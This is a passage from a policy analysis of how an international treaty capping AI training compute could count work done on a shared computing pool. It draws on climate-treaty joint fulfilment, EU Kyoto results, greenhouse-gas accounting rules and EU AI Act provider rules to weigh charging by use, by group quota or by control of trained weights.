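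A few governments have acted without a worldwide method. In 2021 Britain decided to include its share of international aviation and shipping emissions in its legal carbon budget for 2033 to 2037. Since 2024 the EU's emissions trading system has covered all emissions from voyages between EU ports and half of those from voyages between an EU port and one elsewhere. The half share is close to SBSTA's option 5, under which the countries of departure and arrival can split a journey's emissions. Earlier, in 2012, the EU tried to charge airlines for emissions from entire flights to and from Europe, but it suspended the charge on long-distance routes after the United States, China and others objected.

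A state can thus bring an excluded activity back into its own accounts without anyone's permission, although it may not be able to charge other countries' companies. Similarly, A could promise to count its 1.25 in the pool against its own quota even if the treaty didn't require it, but B and C would have no reason to do the same.

Leaving aviation and shipping fuel out of national totals probably did harm, but less than the lack of a cap on each industry. Governments could have set those caps when they excluded the fuel, but they didn't. The precedent is therefore a warning about separate accounts without a limit, and is little evidence of how a capped account would work.

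### An allowance added to the quotas

An allowance that covers all the pool's work must be 2.5×10^26 FLOP a year. The treaty could add this on top of the partners' existing quotas or take it out of them. The table shows both options, with rounded figures in units of 10^26 FLOP a year. "Left" means what remains after each state's training outside the pool.

| Account | Added: quota | Added: left | Carved out: quota | Carved out: left |
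|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.5 | 1.40 | −0.10 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| H (host) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Pool's allowance | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total | 7.2 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 0.1 |

With an added allowance, every state is well within its quota and none has to give anything up. The four states' permitted total rises by 53%, from 4.7 to 7.2. At first the chips still perform 4.6, which leaves A, B, C and H with 2.6 of unused national quota between them. If they bought enough chips to use it, they could train another 26 models at the run limit every year.

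Other members would notice that any group of states could increase its total by building a shared machine, even if those states had no other reason to share one. If A, B and C opened a second pool of the same size on the same terms, the total would reach 9.7, more than twice what the four quotas allow. Rich states would gain most, because they can afford the chips.

An added allowance is easier to defend if negotiators include it when they first set the world total. They could reserve part of the total for shared facilities and divide the rest into quotas. Every state's quota would be smaller as a result, but no state would have to give up quota it already held. States that already had plans for a pool would press for a large reserve, and other states would press for a small one.

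### An allowance carved out of the quotas

Taking the 2.5 out of the four existing quotas keeps the total at 4.7. If each state gives up the same proportion, it keeps

(4.7 − 2.5) ÷ 4.7 ≈ 47%

of its quota. A falls from 3 to 1.40 and can no longer cover the 1.5 it trains at home. H falls from 0.5 to 0.23 and is 0.17 over, though it gets no compute from the pool. B and C have 0.36 to spare between them, enough to cover both shortfalls if they are willing to part with it. After that, the four states have only 0.1 left for growth.

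H would have good reason to refuse these terms. It would lose about 0.27, which is less than the 2.5 it would lose under the territorial rule, but it would still be giving up quota to host other states' work. The partners could exempt H and divide the cut among A, B and C in proportion to their pool time. A would then give up 1.25, B 0.75 and C 0.5, but C's quota is only 0.2. The agency would deduct exactly the same amounts if it charged the users directly. A carve-out in proportion to use therefore makes the same deductions in advance and adds a separate account for no clear benefit.

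The cut would be much smaller if every treaty member contributed. If all the members' quotas add up to 100, each state would give up only 2.5% of its quota. A would keep 2.93 and H 0.49, and all four states could go on training at home. But the four partners would together contribute only about 0.12 of the pool's 2.5, and states outside the partnership would supply the other 95%. Those states might accept this for a facility that works on safety testing and publishes its results, or one where every member can apply for time, but they would be unlikely to accept it for a machine that trains commercial models for A's companies.

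A smaller allowance may be the most practical. The partners could reserve 0.5 for joint projects and charge the remaining 2.0 to the users in the usual proportions. Taking the 0.5 out of the four quotas would reduce each by about 11%.

| State | Reduced quota | Training at home | National jobs in the pool | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.68 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
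| C | 0.18 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.22 |
| H (host) | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.05 |

The total stays at 4.7, and only C is over its quota, by 0.22 rather than the 0.3 under a full user charge. A little compute still counts against H's quota, which might be fair if its researchers can join the shared projects. The drawback is that the operator has to tell shared projects from national ones. A would be tempted to invite a researcher from B into each of its own projects and call them shared. The partners could require that at least two states approve a project and that all of them receive its results, which would give A less reason to do this.

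### Size, ownership and growth

Any of these allowances must be set in FLOP. A limit on the pool's chips wouldn't be enough, because a switch to 8-bit work would still double the FLOP it performs in a year. When the allowance runs out, the operator should have to stop new training jobs or count them against the users' own quotas. The treaty also needs a ceiling on all pool allowances together, or states could get round the limit on each pool by opening more pools. The run limit would still apply to the pool's models, whichever allowance or quota their training counts against.

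The allowance also needs an owner that can refuse a job and loses something if the pool exceeds it. ICAO and the IMO are forums in which states negotiate, and they own no planes or ships. When emissions rose, no one had exceeded an allowance of their own. The pool's operating organisation is a better candidate because it controls the booking system. But if it has no other quota and has legal immunity from H, a penalty may have little effect on it. Before the first job runs, the founding agreement should therefore name the partner states that answer for the organisation and fix each state's share of that responsibility.

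Growth will cause the most trouble, because chips improve quickly and partners will want to replace them. If the allowance covered whatever the pool did, and the pool's capacity doubled every year, the allowance would rise from 2.5 to 20 in three years, more than four times the partners' combined quotas. A better rule would leave the allowance unchanged when the partners install faster chips. They could still enlarge it by transferring national quota or buying permits, so any increase would be taken from another account. If the members later raised or lowered all the quotas, the allowance could change by the same percentage.

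Such a formula would also spare the members from negotiating every change. At the IMO, even an agreed amendment must circulate for six months before adoption if it changes the substance of the text, and a determined minority has delayed the whole framework for much longer. The partners should keep any fees for exceeding the allowance out of the pool's own budget. If the operator could spend them on more chips, it would benefit from each overrun, much as shipowners might under the IMO's new investment option.

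## Letting groups of states meet a combined quota

If the treaty counts each state's use of the pool against its own quota, C exceeds its quota by 0.3×10^26 FLOP a year, while its three partners together are 0.4×10^26 under theirs. The treaty could instead treat all four states as compliant if their combined compute is within their combined quota. Climate negotiators call this joint fulfilment, and often call such a group a bubble. Joint fulfilment leaves the world's permitted total unchanged and doesn't require a separate allowance for the pool.

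### Joint fulfilment in three treaties

The closest model for letting groups of states meet a combined quota is Article 4 of the *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (Centre for International Law, 1997). *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* has a narrower version in Article 2(8). The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* covers combined targets in Article 4(16) to (18).

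| | Kyoto | Montreal | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may form a group | Any industrialised countries with targets | Members of one regional organisation | Any parties |
| What they combine | Emissions | Consumption of the chemicals, but not production | National climate plans |
| When they notify the secretariat | The day they ratify | Before the cut in consumption takes effect | When they submit their plans |
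| Must they state each member's share? | Yes | Not expressly | Yes |
| How long the agreement lasts | The whole commitment period | No fixed term | The period of the plan |
| Who answers for a failure | Each member, for its own share | No rule in the article | Each member, for its own share |

Under the Kyoto Protocol, if a group's combined emissions stay within its combined limit, every member has complied, even one that exceeded its own share. If the group exceeds its limit, each member is responsible for the share set in the group's agreement. When a regional organisation such as the European Union is itself a party to the protocol, the members are responsible both individually and together with the organisation.

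The Paris Agreement does not test whether a group meets a combined target, and each member is responsible for its own emission level however the group performs. Countries choose their own targets under the agreement. An EU proposal published by the Austrian Parliament describes the joint duty as preparing and maintaining the plans and pursuing measures to achieve them. That duty is too loose for a compute quota, which must be binding.

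A combined quota can make compliance easier to check. The Montreal Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If a French company sells a tonne of a controlled chemical to a German one, that tonne moves from France's consumption to Germany's. Their combined consumption doesn't change, so nobody needs to trace the sale to know whether the group complied.

The four states sharing the pool could not use Montreal's clause, because sharing a machine doesn't make them a regional organisation. The ozone treaties define one as an organisation that states "of a given region" have set up and given powers over the treaty's subject (Czech Ministry of the Environment, 2025). Montreal also requires every member of the organisation to take part. A compute treaty could copy this rule by requiring that either all the pool's partners join the group or none do. Otherwise the partners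 could leave out whichever state was heading for a breach and use their spare quota elsewhere.

### How the European Union divided its 8% cut

The fifteen countries then in the European Union promised a joint cut of 8% from base-year emissions, usually those of 1990, for 2008 to 2012. In June 1998 they agreed how to divide the cut. The division took account of expected economic growth, energy mix and industrial structure, according to the UNFCCC's *Agreement between the European Community and its Member States under Article 4* (2002). Luxembourg had to cut its emissions by 28%, while Portugal could raise its emissions by 27%. All fifteen ratified and notified the UN secretariat on the same day, 31 May 2002.

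The next table gives results for some members, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over the five years. The figures come from the European Environment Agency's *Progress towards 2008–2012 Kyoto targets in Europe* (2014) and leave out forest growth and credits bought abroad.

| Member | Agreed change | Allowed | Emitted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | −28% | 47 | 60 | +13 |
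| Germany | −21% | 4,868 | 4,707 | −161 |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | 3,396 | 2,982 | −414 |
| Italy | −6.5% | 2,416 | 2,477 | +61 |
| Spain | +15% | 1,666 | 1,792 | +126 |
| Portugal | +27% | 382 | 362 | −20 |
| All fifteen | −8% | 19,621 | 18,801 | −820 |

Austria and Denmark also emitted more than their shares. The group as a whole cut its emissions by nearly 12%, and the European Commission reports that the EU and its members met their commitments. The arrangement was only partly responsible for the cut, since the European Environment Agency attributes 30% to 50% of the fall in EU emissions from 2008 to 2012 to the recession.

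On a plain reading of Article 4(1), Britain's surplus alone would have covered the excesses of all five members. But the European Environment Agency wrote in 2014 that the group's formal compliance still depended on every member meeting its own target. This is stricter than the treaty text, probably because EU law made the national shares binding. Spain's government planned to buy credits for 145 million tonnes, and the agency pressed Italy to cover a remaining gap of 18 million tonnes. C should therefore not assume that joining a group would give it free use of A's spare quota, since its partners could still require it to pay.

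The members also argued about the baseline. Denmark's emissions had been unusually low in its base year, which made a 21% cut harder than it looked. According to CORDIS's *Environment Council ratifies Kyoto Protocol*, Denmark let ratification go ahead only after agreeing to postpone the argument until 2006, when the EU would convert the percentages into tonnes. Denmark later received 5 million extra tonnes, which reduced its required cut to 19.6%. The pool's partners can avoid this dispute by writing their shares in FLOP from the start.

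### A group rule for compute

Kyoto's steps carry over to compute with a few changes:

1. Before the quota year begins, all the states that use or host the pool sign an agreement and send it to the treaty's agency, which publishes it.
2. The agreement gives each member a level for the year, and the levels add up to exactly the combined quota.
3. If the members' combined compute is within the combined quota, the agency treats all of them as compliant.
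4. If it isn't, each member answers for whatever it used above its level.
5. Membership stays fixed until the year ends, and no state may belong to two groups.
6. The run limit applies to every model the group trains, exactly as it would without the group.

The ban on belonging to two groups prevents double counting. If A joined one group with C and another with D, its spare 0.25 could cover both partners' excesses at once.

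The following table applies the combined test to the pool under user charging, in units of 10^26 FLOP a year. It includes smaller groups, which the treaty would allow only if it dropped the rule that all partners must join.

| Group | Combined quota | Combined use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1.2 | 1.45 | 0.25 over |
| A and C | 3.2 | 3.25 | 0.05 over |
| B, C and H | 1.7 | 1.85 | 0.15 over |
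| A, C and H | 3.7 | 3.65 | 0.05 left |
| A, B and C | 4.2 | 4.2 | nothing left |
| A, B, C and H | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.1 left |

All four states together comply, although C alone does not. A and C together fail because A's spare 0.25 doesn't cover C's excess of 0.3. C can comply only in a group that includes A, so A can still ask a high price for its help, much as it could if C were buying permits.

The four states might agree on these levels:

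| State | Quota | Expected use | Level | Change from quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.75 | 2.85 | −0.15 |
| B | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| H (host) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Total | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0 |

A keeps the spare 0.1 in this version. B and H give up all their room for growth, so they would probably want payment or more time on the machine.

A fixed transfer of quota would help C almost as much. Article 2(5) of the Montreal Protocol lets any party transfer part of its production limit to another for a stated period, if both notify the secretariat and their combined production stays within their combined limits. A, B and H could transfer 0.15, 0.05 and 0.1 to C for a year. But if C then used 0.55 instead of 0.5, it would be in breach even though A had 0.1 to spare. In a group, A's spare quota would cover the excess without a new agreement.

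### What the group gains

With a combined quota, the partners don't have to divide joint jobs to know whether they have complied. The model that institutes in A, B and C trained together with 8×10^24 FLOP adds 0.08 to the group's total whether the institutes divide that compute by money, by hours or equally. The company Tern, which has links to all four states, also stops being a problem, because its compute counts towards the same total whichever state the agency assigns it to.

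The operator still has to record which state each computing job belongs to, because the agency needs each state's figure if the group fails to meet its combined quota. In most years, though, the split would have no consequences, so the partners would have less reason to dispute it.

The EU's second group, made up of the EU, its 28 members and Iceland, took on a joint target of a 20% cut in emissions for 2013 to 2020. The UNFCCC's *Notification of the terms of the agreement to fulfil jointly the commitments* gives each country a level for emissions outside the EU's emissions trading scheme. The EU held the rest of the joint amount, which covered the power stations and factories in the scheme. These sites could trade permits across borders without their emissions counting against any country's level.

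The pool could have an account of the same kind. If A's level for training at home were 1.6, B's 0.2, C's zero and H's 0.4, the remaining 2.5 would cover all the work in the pool. The numbers resemble a treaty allowance taken from the four quotas, but here the partners choose how much each gives up, and states outside the group contribute nothing. The EU was a party to the treaty and could answer for its own account, but the pool's partners would need to say in advance how they would divide any excess on the shared account, for example by their shares of pool time.

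Small states gain most from a combined quota. C, for example, can use its whole fifth of the pool without asking the rest of the world for a larger quota or finding a seller each year.

### What outsiders lose

When states can meet a combined quota, states outside the group no longer benefit from members leaving part of their quotas unused. If the agency tested each state alone and C obeyed, the four would use 4.3 a year for training. As a group they can use the planned 4.6, or up to 4.7 if A uses its spare 0.1. The extra 0.3 to 0.4 is enough to train three or four more models at the run limit. The world's permitted total already included that compute, so outsiders can't fairly say the group has broken its promise, but the arrangement will disappoint anyone who hoped that unused quotas would slow progress.

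The effect would be much larger if a state with a big quota and no chips could join. Suppose D had a quota of 2 and trained nothing. Admitting D would raise the group's combined quota from 4.7 to 6.7, and its partners could buy chips to use the extra quota. The Kyoto countries had a similar worry about surplus emission rights from the first period. They limited how much anyone could carry into the second, and according to the European Commission, the potential buyers, including the EU and Japan, declared that they would not buy the surplus. Requiring group members to share a facility gives some protection, but D could meet that requirement by renting a token amount of time, so the treaty might also require each member to take a minimum share of the use or costs.

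One member may also end up doing most of the training. If B and C gave all their pool time to A, A would use 2.5 in the pool and 1.5 at home, a total of 4.0, which exceeds its own quota of 3. B and H would still use a combined 0.6 at home. The group's total would remain 4.6, so it would comply even though A did 87% of the training.

A ceiling on how far any member may exceed its own quota would prevent this. It should be a fixed amount rather than a percentage, because C needs two and a half times its quota, and the same multiple would let A reach 7.5. A fixed ceiling of 0.3 above quota gives C just what it needs and limits A to 3.3. The ceiling has to apply even when the group passes the combined test, since the test alone would let A exceed the level in the agreement. If the treaty sets a cap on permit purchases, it should count any quota received through a group towards that cap.

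### Larger blocs and the run limit

The main objection to combined quotas is that they create larger blocs, which could concentrate compute and pull ahead of everyone else. The shift to A shows the danger is real. Most research compute is used for experiments, so a laboratory in A with 4.0 to use instead of 3 could learn much more each year. The partners might also get used to planning their training together.

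But merging quotas doesn't create any chips or raise the total the treaty permits. The partners already share a machine, and they could exchange results and weights whether or not they shared a quota. Under the fixed ceiling, A gains at most a tenth of its quota. The objection is a good reason to limit transfers within groups, but not to refuse groups altogether.

Letting states also merge their run limits would be decisive, because each new member would raise the size of the largest legal model. Suppose the treaty let each member contribute an entitlement of 10^25 FLOP to a joint model. The four partners could then train one with 4×10^25 FLOP, which would take the whole pool about 58 days, and thirty states could train one with 3×10^26 FLOP. States that wanted a bigger model would therefore have a strong reason to build a bigger bloc.

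The two limits work differently because they address different harms. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Portugal warms the climate as much as a tonne from Luxembourg, so it makes sense for the two countries to share a total. A yearly compute quota works the same way, since it limits the amount of training in the world. The run limit exists because one very large model may have dangerous abilities that many smaller ones lack, so ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 10^26 FLOP, even though the total compute is the same.

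A group of states also gets no higher run limit than a single state, because the limit applies to each model. If A, B, C and H train a model together, the limit is still 10^25, and the agency has to add up the compute that all of them contribute.

### Joining, leaving and overspending

If a group could admit members at any time, it could avoid a breach by adding a state with unused quota late in the year. For example, if A and C were heading for an excess of 0.05 in December, they could bring in any state with at least that much quota left. The Kyoto Protocol prevented this by fixing a group's terms at ratification. Under Article 4(4), existing commitments do not change when a regional organisation gains or loses members.

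The clause mattered in Europe, where thirteen countries joined the EU after it had ratified and stayed outside the group of fifteen for the first period. Poland and Romania alone emitted about 1.3 billion tonnes less than their limits, largely because heavy industry had collapsed in the 1990s. That is more than the margin by which the fifteen met their target. If the new members had entered the group midway, the fifteen could have stopped cutting and still complied. Governments could obtain some of this surplus, but they had to buy it and record the transfer.

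Iceland joined for the second period without joining the EU. A separate agreement set the terms, and according to the EU's decision on it, negotiators set Iceland's level to treat it like a member state (both documents are on EUR-Lex). A newcomer to the pool could join in the same way at the start of the next quota year. It would wait at most twelve months, far less than under Kyoto's five-year period.

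Leaving is harder to control. The Kyoto Protocol kept a group's agreement in force for the whole commitment period, and under Article 4(4), the commitments for 2013 to 2020 did not change when the United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020. A compute group could likewise hold A to its promise until 31 December, but only while A remains in the treaty. If A withdraws from the treaty on 1 July, the group loses the quota A lent it.

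By then C has used 0.25, half of its level. If the agency returned every member to its original quota on the day A left, C would already be 0.05 over without having broken any promise. A fairer rule would divide the year. Each remaining member would keep half of its level for the first half and get half of its own quota for the second:

C: 0.5 ÷ 2 + 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.35

C could then use another 0.1 before the year ended, instead of the 0.25 it had planned. B would have 0.975 and H 0.45, enough for their expected use. If A left the group by consent but stayed in the treaty, the same formula would give it 2.925, and the four amounts would still add up to 4.7. Because C's chips last for several years, C would be better protected if members also had to give a year's notice before leaving the group.

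A member can also push the group over its combined quota without leaving. Suppose A adds 0.2 of training in December and finishes the year at 2.95. The group's total is then 4.8, which is 0.1 over the quota. B, C and H have kept to their levels and A is 0.1 above its own, so A is responsible for the whole excess.

If the agreement had no levels and the agency fell back on the original quotas, A's 2.95 would be within its quota of 3, but C, which had used exactly what its partners promised it, would be 0.3 over. A could use up the group's remaining quota and leave C in breach, which is why levels have to be in writing before the year starts.

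The partners can also prevent most overuse. When a shared account has spare quota, every member is tempted to use it before the others do, particularly near the end of the year. The pool's operator could refuse any job that would take a state above its level unless the other members agreed, and each state could report its domestic training every month. If A ran the extra jobs at home instead, the others would see the overrun in its next report and could cut their own use to keep the group within its quota, perhaps in return for payment from A.

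## Charging whoever controls the trained model

The state that books time at a shared facility may not be the one that keeps the trained model. A treaty could therefore count the training compute against the quota of the state whose government, company or institute controls the weights. The agency would find out who controls them when the run ends.

Suppose that, of the 0.5 C uses in the pool, 0.4 goes into joint runs with a company in A, and the company keeps the weights. The table compares the two ways of charging, in units of 10^26 FLOP a year.

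| State | Quota | Charged by use | Charged by control | Quota left under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.75 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| B | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| H (host) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.1 |

C moves from 0.3 over its quota to 0.1 under it, which leaves room for one more model at the run limit. A is now in breach, 0.15 over its quota. The two states can't solve this by splitting the 0.4, because C has to shed at least 0.3 and A has room for only 0.25. A could buy 0.15 from B and H, which have exactly that much to spare.

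### Why follow the weights?

If the quotas are meant to stop a few states from collecting most of the powerful models, it makes more sense to charge a training run to A, where the company that controls the weights is based, than to H, which hosts the chips, or C, which booked the hours. When the run ends, the chips are used for other jobs, but the company in A can use its model for years, copy it and train it further. H may host the pool only because it had a site and cheap electricity, and C may have booked the hours only because its share of the machine was free that month.

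Charging whoever controls the weights also covers models that an independent contractor in B trains for a client in A, which user charging could easily miss. With enough such contracts, A's companies could use all of B's and C's quotas as well as their own, giving A 4.2 instead of 3. Charging by control would count those models against A's quota. The European Commission interprets legal duties under the AI Act similarly. If a company has another company develop a model for it and then puts that model on the market, the first company is the "provider" and has to meet the Act's requirements.

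The argument is weaker if the quotas are meant to slow research. C's researchers learn from the joint runs no matter who keeps the weights, and they can apply those lessons to C's next model. Charging A for all of the 0.4 would free C's quota for more experiments.

### Four tests of control

Control is easy to recognise when one company has the only copy of a model and can use it freely, but harder when partners divide these powers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, describes a plan for nine founding countries, led by the United States, to build AI able to do nearly all economically useful work. The project would own the models, encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part. The table applies four possible tests of control to this plan.

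| Test | What it allows | Who passes in Forethought's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a copy | Storing the model, and running it if the file is complete and readable | Nobody, since each member has only an encrypted part |
| Holding the decryption keys | Making the file readable | Any six founding members together |
| Right to deploy or retrain | Putting the model to use or changing it | For deployment, members with two thirds of the votes, including six founding members |
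| Veto | Stopping the others | The United States alone, or any four founding members together |

The United States would have 52% of the votes and half of the computing power, but it couldn't decrypt the weights alone. Six other founding members could decrypt them without American help, but they would lack the votes to deploy the model. The agency might charge the compute to the United States, a group of six members or nobody, depending on how it tests for control.

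Partners could also divide the model itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes model splitting, in which each party holds a different part of the parameters and nobody can train or run the model unless all agree. Researchers have done little work on it. If it became practical, A, B and C could each hold a third of a model, and a test based on complete copies would charge none of them.

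Holding a copy is also a poor test of control because H might store an encrypted backup that it can't open, and it would be odd to charge H for that. Holding the keys is better evidence of control, but a company in A could leave them with a trustee in a state with spare quota.

A veto shouldn't count as control at all. C might want one to stop its partners from releasing a dangerous model, and charging C for it would discourage such safeguards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists shared control among the ways to prevent risky training runs, so a treaty's drafters would probably want more vetoes.

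The best of the four tests is who has the right to deploy and retrain the model, provided that party can use the right in practice. The agency would ask who can run the model and train it further without anyone else's permission. A party still has control if a trustee holds the keys and follows that party's instructions. If no party can act alone, control is joint, and the agency needs a way to divide the charge.

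### Control and equity share in company emissions

Companies with joint ventures have had to divide responsibility for emissions in much the same way. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's 2004 Corporate Standard allows two approaches. Under the equity share approach, a company counts emissions in proportion to its economic interest in an operation. Under the control approach, it counts all the emissions of an operation it controls and none from the others. Control can be financial, meaning the power to direct an operation's policies and benefit from them, or operational, meaning full authority over how the operation runs.

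The choice of approach can greatly change which emissions a company counts. In the standard's example, a fictional chemicals group called Holland Industries owns 43% of one company and controls it, so under the control approach it counts all of that company's emissions. It owns 56% of another company but doesn't control it, so it counts none of that company's emissions. The standard describes BP as using equity share and Shell as using operational control. Shell noted that a majority owner may lack operational control because a minority partner has a veto.

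The same choice arises if investors in A own 60% of the company holding the joint models and control it, while investors in C own the other 40%. The control approach charges the whole 0.4 to A, while equity share charges 0.24 to A and 0.16 to C. Under equity share, A ends the year at 2.99, just within its quota, and C ends at 0.26, which is 0.06 over its quota.

All member states would have to use the same approach. If A reported by equity share and C by control, A would report 0.24, C would report nothing, and 0.16 would go unreported. If they swapped approaches, A would report 0.4 and C 0.16, so 0.16 would be counted twice. A quota system must avoid such double counting. The 2004 standard allows it in voluntary reports but requires trading schemes to avoid it.

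The GHG Protocol has been moving towards assigning emissions by control. Its *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) describes a draft that would drop the equity share method. Only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions to the disclosure organisation CDP used that method in 2023. Under the draft, companies would separately report emissions from investments they don't control, as indirect emissions. The change will take time because the GHG Protocol (2026) announced in July 2026 that it would merge its corporate standards with the International Organization for Standardization's. According to Terrascope, the final version should appear at the end of 2028, and the current rules apply until then.

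Control also suits a compute treaty better, because A's government can order a company it has power over to stop using a model, while C can do little through a 40% shareholding. But a small sale of shares could move the whole 0.4 from one state to another. Joint control needs a different rule, like the exception in the 2004 standard, which divides emissions by equity share if partners have joint financial control.

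The GHG Protocol assigns emissions to whoever controls the plant, whereas this rule charges whoever controls the trained model. Under the Protocol, a company that sells electricity or cement clinker still counts the emissions from producing it in its own direct total. The Protocol therefore offers a way to divide a charge between partners, but it doesn't support moving the charge to whoever receives the finished model.

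### When the agency makes the charge

Even with a clear test of control, the agency has to decide how to handle the charge when weights are transferred. It could charge whoever controls the weights when training ends and never move the charge. It could move the charge with each transfer, crediting the seller and debiting the buyer. Or it could charge every state that has a usable copy the full amount, with no credits.

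The next table applies these methods to one model trained with 6×10^24 FLOP. It shows the total charged to all states, in units of 10^24 FLOP. A correct total equals the compute the chips performed.

| Case | Performed | Charge at creation | Charge moves at transfer | Charge to every holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C each receive a full copy | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| The weights stay in the pool, under its own organisation | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
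| The owner publishes the weights | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 for each state with a copy |
| The owner sells a copy to D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Unidentified thieves take a copy | 6 | 6 | 0 if the victim gets a credit | 6 |
| The developer abandons the run and deletes the weights | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B retrains A's model with another 2.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 |

### Several owners with full copies

A, B and C can each take home a complete copy of a joint model and use it without asking the others. Charging all three in full counts the compute three times. With thirty partners, the total charge would be 180 for a model that took 6 to train. Charging every partner in full would therefore remove the main financial reason to train together.

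Charging every holder in full makes sense if the quotas are meant to limit how many models each state has, because three states with copies have more capability between them than one. But the agency would then be counting access to models, and the quotas would no longer limit the amount of training in the world. A treaty meant to limit each state's models should do so with a separate limit that isn't measured in compute.

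If the quota counts compute, the agency should divide the 6 among A, B and C so that it is counted only once. Dividing it by booked hours would charge A 3.0, B 1.8 and C 1.2, the same as under user charging, so charging whoever controls the model makes no difference when all three receive the weights.

### Weights that stay in the pool

The partners may prefer to keep the weights on the pool's machines and use the model remotely, through an interface that returns answers without revealing the weights. If the pool's organisation decides who may use the model, no state controls it. All three charging methods then give a charge of zero, unless the organisation has its own allowance.

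The 2004 Corporate Standard has the same gap. If a joint venture sets its own operating policies, partners with joint financial control report none of its emissions under the operational control approach. This may only inconvenience companies that report voluntarily, but under a compute treaty, A, B and C could keep every model in the pool and leave the pool's entire 2.5×10^26 FLOP a year out of their accounts. The treaty should treat them as joint controllers and charge them by booked hours.

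Ordinary customers of the interface shouldn't be charged for the compute used to train the model. Forethought's plan, for instance, would sell restricted access to non-member countries, which could lose it if they broke the rules, so they would benefit from the model only as long as the project allowed.

Some forms of access are much closer to ownership, however. A's company could leave the weights in C's name but take an exclusive and permanent licence to use and retrain the model. Leased buildings and equipment raise a similar problem in emissions reporting. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) records a working group member's warning that a company could report lower direct emissions by leasing assets it used to own, although the emissions stayed the same. The group was divided on the remedy. In an indicative poll of 42 members, 13 preferred to follow the balance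 sheet, 9 preferred the right to use the asset, 12 preferred to let the method vary with the company's accounting approach, and the rest abstained.

The right to use a model is a better guide to who controls it than where its file is stored. If an exclusive licence lets A's company retrain the model and shut others out, that should count as control, even if the file never leaves the pool.

### Open release, sale and theft

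When a developer publishes weights, anyone can download them. If the rule charged every holder, one state could use up another's quota. C's yearly quota is 20 in these units, so if A published four models of this size and people in C downloaded them, C would be over its quota without having trained anything. If the charge instead moved to the recipient at transfer, A would get a credit for giving the model away, but no particular buyer would take the debit. A state could then clear its account by publishing everything it trained.

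Releasing a model's weights should therefore leave the original charge in place. The Commission is similarly cautious. It exempts some developers of open models from certain paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk, a class that generally starts at 10^25 FLOP. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that a developer can release the weights and still keep the data, computing power and documentation behind the model to itself.

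A sale has a named buyer to charge, but the seller may keep a copy of the model. If A's company sells a copy to a company in D, the agency could debit D by 6 and credit A by 6, which would keep the total correct. A's company could promise to delete its own copy, but inspectors could hardly confirm that it had. A model with 10^11 parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A's company could therefore sell the same model to ten buyers, and A could ask for ten credits.

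Charging only when a model is created avoids this, but it lets a rich state buy models without using any quota. D could order a model from a company in C and call the delivery a sale. To prevent this, the treaty could use any agreement made before training ended to determine who controls the model. It could presume that such an agreement existed if the developer sells exclusive rights within a year. An ordinary sale of an old model would not change the charge.

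Theft shouldn't change the debit either. Crediting the victim would reward careless security and tempt developers to report thefts that never happened. If investigators identify the thieves, the agency could penalise their state for the theft, but debiting 6 from that state as well would count the same compute twice. A state outside the treaty would have no quota to debit. Forethought's plan relies on strong security and divided keys to prevent theft, which is more useful than any accounting rule applied after a model has been stolen.

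### Abandoned runs

If a developer stops a run after 6×10^24 FLOP and deletes the weights, no state would be charged because there is no model left to control, even though the run used the pool's compute and the researchers learned from it. A developer close to its quota could also delete a disappointing model in December to reduce its total for the year.

This gap would cover about nine tenths of the pool's compute if its users put as large a share into experiments and other research as OpenAI did in 2024. The agency could not realistically track who holds the weights from experiments, because there would be thousands of short-lived files. It should instead charge this work to the users when the chips perform it.

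### A model retrained by another state

Suppose a company in B obtains A's model, which took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, and trains it further with 2.5×10^24 FLOP. B's company controls the new version, but A's company still has the original. Charging B for the full 8.5×10^24 FLOP without crediting A would count the original 6×10^24 FLOP twice.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For A's model the threshold is 2×10^24 FLOP, so B's company would become the provider. The Commission chose a proportion because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. Scher and colleagues' ceiling on further training is fixed at 10^23 FLOP, one twentieth of the threshold for A's model.

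If B's company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A's model would normally be in the second group, so the threshold would drop to about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth of what it was. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the original's actual training compute.

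The test applies only to modifications made by someone other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that an earlier draft would have allowed a developer's own changes to create a new model, but the final text treats all of the developer's later training as part of the same model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, the Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. If compute were charged by the same reasoning, fine-tuning ordered by customers in B could count against A's quota.

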